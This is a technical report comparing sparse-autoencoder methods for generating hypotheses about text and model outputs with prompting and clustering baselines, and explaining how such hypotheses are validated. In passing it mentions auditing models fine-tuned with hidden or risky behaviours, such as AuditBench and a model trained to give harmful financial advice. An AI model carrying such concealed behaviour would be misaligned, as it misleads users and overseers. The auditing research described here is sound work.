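# How Often Sparse-Autoencoder Hypotheses Survive Confirmation, Compared with Simpler Baselines

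## How hypotheses about text and model outputs are generated

Hypothesis generation from text means searching for plain-language statements about how two bodies of writing differ, or about which features of a text predict some outcome. A newspaper may want to know what makes readers click on a headline. A developer may have several thousand responses each from an older language model and its replacement, and want to find out how they differ without a guess to start from. Existing evaluations help little here because they detect only what they were designed to measure, so a new tendency to give risky advice can go unnoticed if nobody thought to look for it.

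*Model diffing* is the systematic search for differences between models. Some versions inspect the models' internal workings, but this report is concerned with those that use only the models' outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these also work on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see. They produce a list of hypotheses, such as "Model A asks more clarifying questions". Nobody can read thousands of responses with steady attention, so an automatic method has to find the hypotheses. Sparse autoencoders are one such method. The simpler alternatives are to prompt a language model directly, or to cluster or model text embeddings.

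### Dense embeddings and sparse autoencoders

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then search and group documents by arithmetic alone. One widely used OpenAI model produces 1,536 numbers, or dimensions, per text. The embeddings are "dense" in that nearly every number is non-zero, and no single number has a readable meaning. An analyst who finds that the 900th number is higher in Model A's responses cannot tell from this how the responses differ. This is because, as O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, the network has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so it spreads each concept over many dimensions and uses each dimension for many concepts.

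A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites such a list in a longer but mostly empty form. Its encoder turns the input $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list $\mathbf{a}$, and its decoder tries to rebuild the input from $\mathbf{a}$:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

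The function $\sigma$ typically replaces negative values with zero, and each entry of $\mathbf{a}$ is a *latent*. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to bring the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ closer to $\mathbf{x}$ while keeping most latents at zero, either by penalising the size of $\mathbf{a}$ or by keeping only its $k$ largest entries. O'Neill and colleagues chose the second method because the penalty also shrinks the remaining values below their true level. One of their SAEs turns 1,536 numbers into 3,072 latents, of which only 16 are active for any given text. Because so few latents can be active for each input, a latent tends to represent one recurring property.

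In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used sparse autoencoders to extract many interpretable features from a very small language model, with the aim of understanding the model itself. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead used them to analyze text that a different model may have written.

Latents have no names after training, so a second language model writes a short description of each one, such as "mentions of dogs", called the *latent label*. The model usually does this by comparing passages on which the latent is active with passages on which it is not. Jiang and colleagues describe using ten of each.

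The input $\mathbf{x}$ can be a language model's hidden states or a text embedding. Jiang and colleagues use hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally at each token (a word or a piece of one). Their SAE has 65,536 latents, and the company Goodfire trained it on a large collection of chatbot conversations, so an analyst can apply it to new text without further training. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, train an SAE on text embeddings, one per document. They fit it to the dataset under study, with roughly a thousand latents, because they want the concepts of that domain rather than of language in general. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar design for search systems.

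A toy document shows what comes out of an SAE on hidden states. Take the response "Your dog may be unwell. How old is he?" and three latents, with invented values:

| Latent label | Highest value in the first sentence | Highest value in the second sentence | Value for the whole document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of dogs | 6.1 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Asks the user for more information | 0 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
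| Uses a Markdown table | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column takes the largest value that each latent reaches anywhere in the document, an operation called max-pooling. This reduces a text of any length to a list with one entry per latent. It also discards repetition, so a response with one question and a response with ten can look alike.

### One comparison by three routes

Suppose that Models A and B respond to the same 1,000 prompts, and that A more often generates requests for missing details before answering. The analyst does not know about this difference yet.

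To generate hypotheses with an SAE, the analyst passes every response through a *reader model*, the language model on whose hidden states the SAE was trained. The reader need not be the model that wrote the text. Jiang and colleagues use Llama 3.3 70B to read the output of Grok-4 and other systems. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 3 to read transcripts of the board game Diplomacy played by a Qwen model. After max-pooling, each response has one tag for every latent that was active in it, and the analyst counts how many of each model's responses have each tag. If the latent "asks the user for more information" is active in 310 of A's responses and 90 of B's, the frequency difference is 22 percentage points, and the latent ranks high on her list.

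Several latents at the top of that list may cover the same habit, and some labels fit poorly. Jiang and colleagues therefore take up to 200 latents with the largest differences above three points, have a language model write new labels from examples, and have it condense the result into at most ten hypotheses. Yan and colleagues group latents with similar explanations into *meta-features* and treat each group as one hypothesis. Kempf and colleagues change an earlier step by giving the reader model the prompt along with the response, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend. They still pool over the response only.

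The ranking step changes when the target is a label, such as a restaurant's star rating, rather than a second dataset. Movva and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the label from all the latents at once, with a penalty that forces most coefficients to zero. The latents with nonzero coefficients become the hypotheses.

Direct prompting does not use an SAE. A language model is shown a prompt along with A's and B's responses, and lists the differences it finds, such as that A is more tentative, that A asks how old the dog is, or that B uses headings. Repeating this over 1,000 prompts produces thousands of remarks, which must then be condensed. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) established much of this approach in *VibeCheck*. They gave GPT-4o small batches of response pairs, asked for axes of difference such as "formal to friendly", and kept the axes that came up most often. Jiang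 and colleagues built two baselines on this approach. One summarises the remarks in batches, and the other sorts them into ten clusters and names each cluster.

Kempf and colleagues use a more elaborate clustering procedure. They first replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" are grouped together. They embed and cluster the remarks, and a language model writes one hypothesis per cluster. They then restore the names and assign the hypothesis to the model that most of the remarks described. They discard the cluster if that majority is below 65 per cent. In the running example, remarks about A asking for the dog's age, the user's budget or the version of a program would ideally merge into "asks for missing details".

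The embedding route also uses clustering, but it clusters the responses themselves rather than remarks about them. The analyst embeds all 2,000 responses, groups them, and has a language model name each group from a sample. Movva and colleagues use BERTopic, a standard tool of this kind, as a baseline, and add a regression to pick the clusters that best predict their label. The difficulty for model diffing is that dense embeddings tend to group texts by subject. Both models answered the same prompts, so a cluster about pet health will hold about as many answers from A as from B, and the clarifying questions may be scattered across every cluster. Jiang and colleagues saw this tendency when they clustered solutions to school mathematics problems. They wanted to group the solutions by style of reasoning, but the dense embeddings separated problems about money from problems about time.

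All three methods use a language model to word the final hypothesis, but they find candidates differently: by counting latents from a fixed dictionary, by having a language model read the responses, or by using the geometry of embeddings. A fixed dictionary makes counting easy because the same latent means the same thing in every response, but the SAE cannot flag a property for which it has no latent. The Goodfire SAE comes with labels for only 61,521 of its latents, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that labels are missing because Goodfire removed many features for harmful content. If so, the SAE would be less useful for finding harmful behaviour. A language model reading pairs of responses can describe any difference, but it then has to reconcile thousands of loosely worded remarks.

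### Why a proposed hypothesis needs a separate test

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a common argument that interpretability tools are well suited to generating hypotheses because their outputs are not reliable enough to trust fully. This argument makes sense only if the hypotheses are then checked with another method.

Labels are one source of error. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that a language model shown only the examples that activate a latent most strongly often writes too narrow a label, while examples from the whole activation range can produce one too broad to mean much. According to *SAGE* (2025), some latents respond to several unrelated patterns, so a single label for them is bound to mislead. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes invented and over-general explanations as widespread.

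One remedy is to test the label before using it. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, ask a language model to predict, from the label alone, how strongly a latent responds to each of 50 documents, and drop the latent if the predictions correlate too weakly with its actual responses. Movva and colleagues prove that the labelled concept separates high outcomes from low ones at least as well as the latent does, minus an amount that grows with the mismatch between label and latent. A strongly predictive latent can therefore produce a worthless hypothesis if its label is bad.

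Direct prompting avoids latent labels, but a language model asked for differences between two models will usually supply some, even if the models don't differ consistently. Summarising the text also loses detail. Yan and colleagues, who use prompting alongside their SAE, shorten each game transcript from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000 before giving it to the model that proposes hypotheses, and they also summarise the summaries. A summary can also group unrelated remarks under a phrase that fits none of them well.

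Chance alone could produce false hypotheses even if every label and summary were accurate. Suppose 10,000 latents are each active in 10 per cent of responses from both models in the long run, so there is no real difference between the models on any of them. In independent samples of 1,000 responses from each model, about 250 of those latents would still differ by more than three percentage points. A method that ranks latents by difference would put these chance differences near the top. Direct prompting and clustering have the same problem whenever they keep the most striking patterns out of many. Checking a hypothesis again on the same responses does not help, because the difference is present in those responses.

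The usual protection is *held-out data*, texts that the analyst uses only for testing. Kempf and colleagues generate hypotheses from 1,000 prompts and test them on another 500. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) split the data by prompt, so that near-identical answers to one prompt cannot end up in both sets.

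Testing a few dozen hypotheses on several hundred texts requires many thousands of decisions about whether a hypothesis applies to a text. Most studies therefore use an *LLM judge* instead of human readers. The judge is a language model that receives the hypothesis with a text or a pair of texts and returns a verdict. Jiang and colleagues have the judge check each response for the property. Kempf and colleagues show the judge both responses in random order, and it answers with one model, the other, or neither. It is not told which model the hypothesis favours. Judges make mistakes too, and Pope and colleagues treat theirs as a noisy measuring device whose scores need statistical testing. The *survival rate* is the share of hypotheses that pass. It means little without a description of the test, since studies differ in what they require of a hypothesis and in whether they test it on new data.

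Researchers take three positions on how the methods compare. Jiang et al. and Movva et al. hold that SAEs yield hypotheses that stand up better than those from simpler methods, at least on harder comparisons. Kempf et al. hold that a well-built prompting pipeline does about as well. A more sceptical position, based on probing and concept-detection studies that Yan et al. cite, is that on practical tasks SAEs add little to what simple baselines can already do.

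## What counts as surviving confirmation

Researchers use six main tests to decide whether a hypothesis has survived. The tests differ in which texts the judge reads, what it decides about each one, and how strong the result has to be. A hypothesis can therefore pass one test and fail another even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### Tests on the data that produced the hypothesis

The simplest test compares how often a judge finds a property in each dataset. Jiang and colleagues have the judge read one response at a time and answer no when unsure. They count a hypothesis as valid if the difference in frequency exceeds one percentage point, and they call the share of valid hypotheses the *verification rate*. When they compare one model with several others, they subtract the highest frequency among the others from that model's frequency. A property that is equally common in Grok-4 and one of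 the nine other models therefore fails, even if the other eight lack it.

One point is a low bar. With 1,000 responses per model, a gap of 11 responses is enough to pass, and chance could produce that. Each hypothesis that passes also counts as one valid hypothesis, however large the difference. For example, two hypotheses about Gemini 2.5 Pro passed. Its responses open with a confident or enthusiastic offer of help 50.9 points more often than those of the next-highest model, and contain insincere or sarcastic agreement 1.2 points more often.

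Kempf and colleagues also test hypotheses on the data that produced them, but they use a judge that compares the two responses to each prompt. They reject a hypothesis if the judge's verdicts contradict its stated direction. The *acceptance rate* is the share of hypotheses they don't reject.

Whether the judge reads responses singly or in pairs affects which hypotheses can pass. For example, if nearly every response from both models contains some hedging, a judge that reads them singly will label almost all of them tentative. The difference between the models will then be close to zero, even though one that compares responses in pairs could still pick out the more tentative response. Hypotheses about length are a clearer case, because a response can only be "shorter" than something else.

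Kempf and colleagues describe acceptance as a consistency check, not a measure of generalisation. A consistency check tests whether a hypothesis describes the data it came from, while generalisation means that it also holds for texts that played no part in generating it. A low acceptance rate suggests that the method is unreliable. A high rate is weaker evidence, because a difference that arose by chance in these responses would also pass. The one-point test is a consistency check too, because the judge reads the same responses from which the SAE produced the hypothesis.

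### Frequency and accuracy on held-out pairs

To measure generalisation, Kempf and colleagues run their paired judge on $n$ new pairs of responses. For hypothesis $h$ and pair $i$, the verdict $J(h,i)$ is 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. They calculate a frequency and an accuracy:

$$f(h) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } J \neq 0}{n}, \qquad \text{acc}(h) = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } J = 1}{\text{number of pairs with } J \neq 0}$$

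Frequency is how often the behaviour appears. Accuracy is how often the hypothesis points to the right model when the behaviour appears, and 0.5 is chance level. Kempf and colleagues report both without setting a pass mark, so anyone who wants to calculate a survival rate has to choose a pass mark themselves.

A single number can combine the two. The *verified frequency difference* (vfd) is the share of all pairs in which the hypothesis points the right way, minus the share in which it points the wrong way. The right-way share is $f \cdot \text{acc}$ and the wrong-way share is $f \cdot (1-\text{acc})$, so

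$$\text{vfd} = f \cdot \text{acc} - f \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) = f\,(2\,\text{acc} - 1)$$

Suppose a hypothesis applies to 50 of 500 held-out pairs and is right on 45 of them. Then $f = 50/500 = 0.10$, $\text{acc} = 45/50 = 0.90$, and $\text{vfd} = 0.10 \times 0.80 = 0.08$. Subtracting the 5 wrong pairs from the 45 right ones and dividing by 500 also gives 0.08.

Jiang and colleagues' frequency difference has the same structure when both models answer the same prompts. Pairs in which both responses have the property cancel out, so only pairs in which exactly one response has it affect the result.

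Very different hypotheses can have the same vfd. Kempf and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis that applies to only 10 per cent of pairs but is always right ($f = 0.10$, $\text{acc} = 1.00$), and another that applies to every pair but is right only 55 per cent of the time ($f = 1.00$, $\text{acc} = 0.55$). Both have a vfd of 0.10. Over 500 pairs, the first is right 50 times and never wrong, while the second is right 275 times and wrong 225 times.

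Kempf and colleagues compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. One hypothesis was that the fine-tuned model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". It applied to 3.4 per cent of held-out pairs and was right every time, which gives a vfd of 0.034. Another was that the fine-tuned model's responses are much shorter. It applied to 82.6 per cent of pairs with 94.2 per cent accuracy, for a vfd of about 0.73. By vfd, brevity is more than twenty times as important as harmful advice. A threshold of 0.05 on vfd would discard the harmful-advice hypothesis, while a threshold of 90 per cent on accuracy would keep both.

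### Significance in a joint regression

Movva and colleagues need a different test because their hypotheses predict a label, such as a review's star rating or a speaker's party. A judge marks every held-out text for each of 20 hypotheses, so that $z_j$ is 1 if hypothesis $j$ applies to the text and 0 if it does not. They then fit one regression to all 20 sets of marks at once:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \dots + \beta_{20} z_{20}$$

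This is the form for star ratings, and they use the logistic version for two-way labels such as party. A hypothesis passes if its coefficient $\beta_j$ differs significantly from zero. Because they test 20 hypotheses together, they apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by 20 and gives a threshold of $p < 0.0025$.

Each coefficient measures what a hypothesis adds when the other 19 marks stay the same, so the result depends on whether the hypothesis is distinct from the others as well as whether it is true. For example, "complains about rude staff" and "criticises the attitude of staff" might both be true of low-rated reviews and apply to almost the same reviews. Few reviews would then have one property without the other, which makes it hard to separate their contributions. If the two sets of marks have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of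 each coefficient is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A coefficient that would have been six standard errors from zero is then less than two away, and the corrected threshold requires about three, so both hypotheses could fail even though both are true.

Movva and colleagues want this penalty because they aim to count distinct findings, but it does not remove every duplicate. With 10,000 held-out restaurant reviews, small differences between similar hypotheses could reach significance. One prompting method in their comparison produced both "expresses a willingness to return or recommend the restaurant to others" and "expresses a desire to return or recommends the place to others", and both passed.

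A hypothesis can also pass with almost no predictive value of its own. Movva and colleagues report a *separation score*, the average outcome among texts to which the hypothesis applies minus the average among the rest. In their data on congressional speeches, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" passes with a score of 0.01, meaning that the share of Republican speakers is only one percentage point higher among speeches about growth than among other speeches. This could happen if speeches about growth also often attack tax breaks for the wealthy, which Democrats do more than Republicans. In a simple comparison, the association between those attacks and Democratic speakers would nearly cancel the association between growth and Republican speakers, but the regression would separate the two.

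Pope and colleagues test each hypothesis separately, which avoids the penalty for overlap. Their judge reads one held-out response at a time, without knowing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well it fits the behaviour that the hypothesis attributes to one of the models. They then use a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, to check whether the scores separate the models. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false hypotheses among those that pass. Bonferroni is stricter because it limits the probability of even one false pass. Two true hypotheses that repeat each other can both pass, so they group similar ones afterwards. They also measure whether a hypothesis found on one group of prompts separates the models on other groups, which is a broader test of generalisation than new prompts of the same kind.

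### Help with a sorting task

A hypothesis can be true and distinct but still not useful. Yan and colleagues test usefulness by showing a judge two 250-token excerpts from their Diplomacy transcripts, one from the first five batches of training and one from the last five, and asking which came earlier. The judge does this once without the hypothesis and once with it, and the hypothesis passes if accuracy rises significantly. People can do the same task.

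Yan and colleagues use McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs that the judge got right in one condition and wrong in the other. Let $b$ be the number it got right only with the hypothesis, and $c$ the number it got right only without it. If the hypothesis made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. Suppose that, out of 50 pairs, the hypothesis corrects 15 answers and spoils 5. Accuracy rises by $(15-5)/50$, or 20 percentage points. The probability of a split at least this uneven in 20 coin tosses is

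$$p = 2 \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} \approx 0.041$$

The hypothesis passes at the 0.05 level. With a split of 14 to 6, accuracy would still rise by 16 points, but $p$ would be about 0.12 and the hypothesis would fail.

What a pass means depends on how the researchers choose the excerpts. In the main version of the test, they select a passage that shows the behaviour, such as one where the latent was active, from the stage where it should be more common, and draw the other excerpt at random. Suppose imperial role-play were equally rare early and late in training. The late excerpt would still contain it and the early one usually would not, so a judge following the hypothesis would sort most pairs correctly. Evidence that the behaviour became more common has to come from elsewhere, such as the correlation between the latent's activity and the training step.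 Yan and colleagues also tried drawing both excerpts at random, and found similar average gains for single latents and for hypotheses from prompting.

Some true hypotheses fail because the task is poorly suited to testing them. For instance, a change in how often the agent is eliminated early from the game is hard to see in 250 tokens.

### New experiments

The remaining test is to write prompts that should elicit the behaviour and check whether it appears. Jiang and colleagues noticed from their latents that newer OpenAI models seemed to personify objects more often when playing a character. To test this, they had GPT-4o write 185 role-play prompts, collected responses from five generations of models, and used a judge to measure how often each model personified objects.

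They went further with Tulu-3, an openly documented language model whose training data contained mathematics problems with the phrase "I hope it is correct" in their answers. They identified five features of the prompts that might trigger the phrase, then wrote new prompts that varied those features, such as whether a problem had several parts or included a character. Tulu-3 had learned to produce the phrase when a problem had both several parts and a character, and this partly carried over to coding questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used for comparison, never produced it. Unlike comparing existing responses, varying the prompts gives evidence about what causes a behaviour.

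A new experiment needs a comparison model, because a prompt written to elicit a behaviour may elicit it from any model. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark built from models with hidden behaviours, includes instructions for a language model that designs such tests. The instructions require prompts that distinguish the target from a baseline, not just prompts on which the target shows the behaviour. One version also calls for borderline cases, to find where the behaviour stops.

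Results from targeted prompts may not carry over to ordinary use. Kempf and colleagues studied a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, which it does when asked "What should I wear to a wedding?". Among 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they found only 57 that were well suited to eliciting the assumption. Even on those 57, with 200 responses per prompt from each model, the original and fine-tuned models each made the assumption in under 7 per cent of responses, with no significant difference between them. The hypothesis "the fine-tuned model assumes a female user" could therefore pass a targeted experiment and fail on held-out WildChat prompts, with each result correct for the prompts tested.

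In another kind of experiment, Yan and colleagues added ten hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained Diplomacy agent and measured its score. This tests whether the behaviours help an agent play well, not whether they became more common during training. Because they added all ten at once, the result cannot show which of them affected the score.

| Test | Data used | Threshold | What a pass shows | What a pass does not show |
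|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged frequency difference | Same responses that produced the hypothesis | Difference above one percentage point | The property is more frequent in one dataset | That the difference is large or will recur |
| Acceptance by a paired judge | Same pairs that produced the hypothesis | Verdicts do not contradict the stated direction | The hypothesis fits its own data | Generalisation to new data |
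| Frequency and accuracy | Held-out pairs | None fixed; the analyst chooses | With high accuracy, the hypothesis picks the right model on new prompts | That the behaviour is common, unless frequency is also high |
| Joint regression | Held-out labelled texts | $p < 0.0025$ for 20 hypotheses | The hypothesis adds information to the other 19 | A sizeable link with the label on its own |
| Sorting task with McNemar's test | Excerpts from the training run under study, often selected to show the behaviour | Higher accuracy, with $p < 0.05$ | The description helps a judge or person sort these excerpts | That the behaviour became more common, if the excerpts were selected to show it |
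| New experiment | New responses to prompts written for the purpose | Set by the experimenter | The behaviour appears under the chosen conditions | How often it appears in ordinary use |

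## The case for sparse autoencoders on labelled datasets

When every text has a label, it is fairly easy to test a hypothesis by checking whether it helps predict the labels of new texts. The best evidence that SAE hypotheses survive more often comes from data of this kind. HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva and colleagues, produced 60 hypotheses on three real datasets, and 45 were significant on held-out texts. The best of three simpler methods reached 24 out of 60.

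### How HypotheSAEs works

The method trains an SAE on the embeddings of the texts under study. For each dataset, Movva and colleagues chose the SAE size that best predicted the label on validation texts. They used 1,024 latents for 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews and 4,096 for 114,000 excerpts from congressional speeches, both with 32 active per text. For news headlines, they combined an SAE of 256 latents with one of 32. A large SAE may learn a latent for cheap cocktails at happy hour but none for prices in general, and adding a small one helps cover the broader concepts.

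The regression that then selects latents is a Lasso. If $\mathbf{y}$ holds the labels of $N$ texts and $Z$ holds the value of every latent for every text, the regression looks for the coefficients $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert \mathbf{y} - Z\boldsymbol{\beta} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \boldsymbol{\beta} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the prediction error and the second is the penalty, which leaves fewer latents as $\lambda$ grows. Movva and colleagues search for the $\lambda$ that leaves one latent for each hypothesis they want, usually 20. In the headline data, each item is a pair of headlines for the same article, and the label is the one that drew more clicks. For these pairs, the regression uses the difference between the two headlines' latent values.

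To label a selected latent, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, then names a concept found only in the strong group. This is harder than comparing the strong group with texts that don't activate the latent at all. For instance, if a latent responds strongly to food poisoning and weakly to other complaints about food, "complains about food" would fit both groups, so GPT-4o has to be more specific.

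GPT-4o writes three candidate labels in this way, each from a different sample. GPT-4o-mini then judges whether each label fits each of 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts, and Movva and colleagues keep the label for which these judgements best match the latent's activations. They measure this match, or *fidelity*, by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. They don't discard any latents at this step, so a latent whose best label is poor still produces one of the 20 hypotheses.

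### The triangle inequality

A label may predict the outcome less well than its latent does, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two can differ. Let $Z$ be 1 if the latent is active in a text and 0 if not, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text contains the concept named in the label, and let $Y$ be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The separation score of the latent, taken here without its sign, is

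$$S(Z) = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\bigr|$$

$S(\hat{Z})$ is the same quantity for the concept. The result, which they call a triangle inequality, is

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0], \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Precision is the share of texts containing the concept that activate the latent, and recall is the share of texts activating the latent that contain the concept. When the concept and the latent's activation are both rare, the denominator is close to 1, so $\delta$ is roughly the shortfall from a perfect match.

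A worked case shows how much this guarantees. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 speeches are by Republicans. A latent is active in 100 speeches, its label applies to 100, and 80 speeches are in both groups. The two right-hand columns give two possible distributions of the Republican speeches:

| Speeches | Number | Republican, ordinary mismatch | Republican, worst mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent active, concept present | 80 | 56 | 50 |
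| Latent active, concept absent | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Latent inactive, concept present | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 880 | 440 | 450 |

In both cases, 70 per cent of the speeches in which the latent is active are Republican, compared with 50 per cent of the other speeches, so $S(Z) = 0.20$. Precision and recall are both 0.80, and $\delta = 0.20/0.90 \approx 0.222$. The inequality therefore gives a lower bound on $S(\hat{Z})$ of $0.20 - 0.222 = -0.022$, which is uninformative because a separation score cannot be negative.

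With the ordinary mismatch, 66 per cent of speeches with the concept are Republican, against 50.4 per cent of the rest, so $S(\hat{Z}) \approx 0.156$. The loss is 0.044, a fifth of what the bound allows. With the worst mismatch, the figures are 50 per cent and 52.2 per cent, so the concept is slightly associated with the wrong party. The bound is loose for ordinary labelling errors because it has to cover errors that line up perfectly with the outcome.

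Precision and recall would both have to reach 0.91 to guarantee even half of this latent's score. The inequality also gives no information about significance in a joint regression, so the survival rate has to be measured experimentally.

Movva and colleagues tested how much labels matter on Yelp. They generated ten labels for each of 20 latents and compared the best-matching label with the worst. The median F1 score was 0.79 for the best labels and 0.53 for the worst. Together, the best labels explained 76 per cent of the variance in held-out star ratings, and the worst explained 61 per cent. For one latent, the best label was "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" and the worst was a vague phrase about restaurants trying to respond to a complaint. The billing label alone explained 10 per cent of the variance, while the vague one had no significant correlation with ratings.

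### The three baselines

BERTopic, the embedding-based baseline, compresses text embeddings to fewer dimensions, groups nearby texts into clusters, and finds the words most typical of each cluster. Movva and colleagues used Lasso to choose the 20 clusters that best predicted the label. GPT-4o named each cluster from its typical words, ten of its documents and ten from outside the cluster. BERTopic assigns each text to a single cluster, whereas many SAE latents can activate on the same text.

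NLParam, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2024, also starts from embeddings. It trains a neural network to predict the label through a bottleneck of 20 units, and a language model proposes a description of each unit. It then repeatedly tries new descriptions, keeping one only if a language model's annotations for it improve the prediction. NLParam's units are trained on the labels from the start, while the SAE's latents are learned without them.

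HypoGeniC, from Zhou and colleagues (2024), is the direct-prompting baseline. A language model reads a few labelled examples and proposes hypotheses. The method scores each hypothesis by how well it predicts the labels of further examples, then prompts the model again with the examples whose labels were predicted incorrectly.

### Results on headlines, reviews and speeches

Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini applied them to held-out texts, and a hypothesis survived if it was significant in the joint regression after Bonferroni correction. The table gives the number of survivors and, in brackets, how well all 20 hypotheses together predicted the outcome. For Headlines and Congress, the bracketed figure is the AUC, the probability that the regression ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). For Yelp, it is $R^2$, the share of variance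 explained.

| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 |

The gap is widest on Headlines, where 15 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs survived, against 5 from the next method. On Yelp the counts were 15 and 12, a difference that could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test gives a $p$-value of about 0.004 for Headlines and about 0.5 for Yelp if every hypothesis counts as an independent trial, which is only roughly true. Without Headlines, HypotheSAEs has 30 survivors out of 40, and BERTopic comes second with 22.

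BERTopic is probably poorly suited to the headline pairs. Both headlines in a pair are about the same article, so they will often fall into the same cluster, which then cannot help predict which one drew more clicks. The headlines differ in their phrasing, and the surviving SAE hypotheses include references to being surprised or shocked, which went with more clicks, and direct questions to the reader, which went with fewer. All 15 stayed significant when Movva and colleagues controlled for five hypotheses that an earlier marketing study had found with a language model and validated with human annotators.

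On Yelp, the count of 15 overstates how many different things the SAE found, because six of the surviving hypotheses are about staff or service, including "criticizes the behavior or attitude of staff" and "mentions rude or aggressive behavior from restaurant staff". HypoGeniC's list was repetitive too, but its hypotheses predicted ratings slightly better than the SAE's. Some of them come close to restating the task. For example, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" means almost the same thing as a low rating. BERTopic's surviving hypotheses were divided by cuisine, with separate complaints about sushi, pizza, and Italian and Chinese dishes.

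The methods differ much less in predictive performance than in how many of their hypotheses survive confirmation. On Congress, HypoGeniC had a third as many significant hypotheses as HypotheSAEs but an AUC only 0.02 lower. A few broad hypotheses, such as "emphasizes the need for government accountability", can provide most of the predictive information. The SAE's advantage is mainly breadth, which matters more to a researcher who wants specific leads than to one who wants accurate predictions. Three outside researchers rated the significant hypotheses from Headlines and Congress. By majority vote, 23 of the SAE's 30 were both helpful and interpretable, while BERTopic, in second place, had 7.

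### How the number of proposals affects the rate

Movva and colleagues also ran HypotheSAEs on Congress with 100 hypotheses instead of 20. The number of significant hypotheses rose from 15 to 33, but the survival rate fell from 75 to 33 per cent. Of the 33, 28 stayed significant when the researchers controlled for lists of partisan phrases from an earlier study of congressional speech.

The rate is probably lower because Lasso has to select weaker latents to reach 100 hypotheses, and because each hypothesis must add information beyond 99 others instead of 19. If the same correction applied, the significance threshold also fell from 0.0025 to 0.0005. A survival rate therefore depends on the number of hypotheses requested as well as the method. A method that proposes only its ten best candidates may look more reliable than one that proposes 100, even if the longer list contains more true findings.

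### Recovering known topics

On real data nobody knows the full list of true hypotheses, so Movva and colleagues also built tasks with known answers. They took Wikipedia articles and summaries of US congressional bills that people had sorted into narrow topics. They labelled a text positive if it belonged to any of the five most common topics, then tested whether each method could recover those topics from the labelled texts. A harder version of the Wikipedia task used 15 topics.

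The evaluation paired each proposed hypothesis with the true topic it matched best and scored the pairs in two ways. The F1 score measures how well the hypothesis picks out the same held-out texts as the topic. The surface similarity score comes from GPT-4o, which compares the wording of the two and gives 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for a different one.

| Method | Wiki, 5 topics: F1 / surface | Wiki, 15 topics: F1 / surface | Bills, 5 topics: F1 / surface |
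|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 / 0.70 | 0.47 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.78 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.40 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.88 |
| NLParam | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.50 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.39 | 0.25 / 0.30 |

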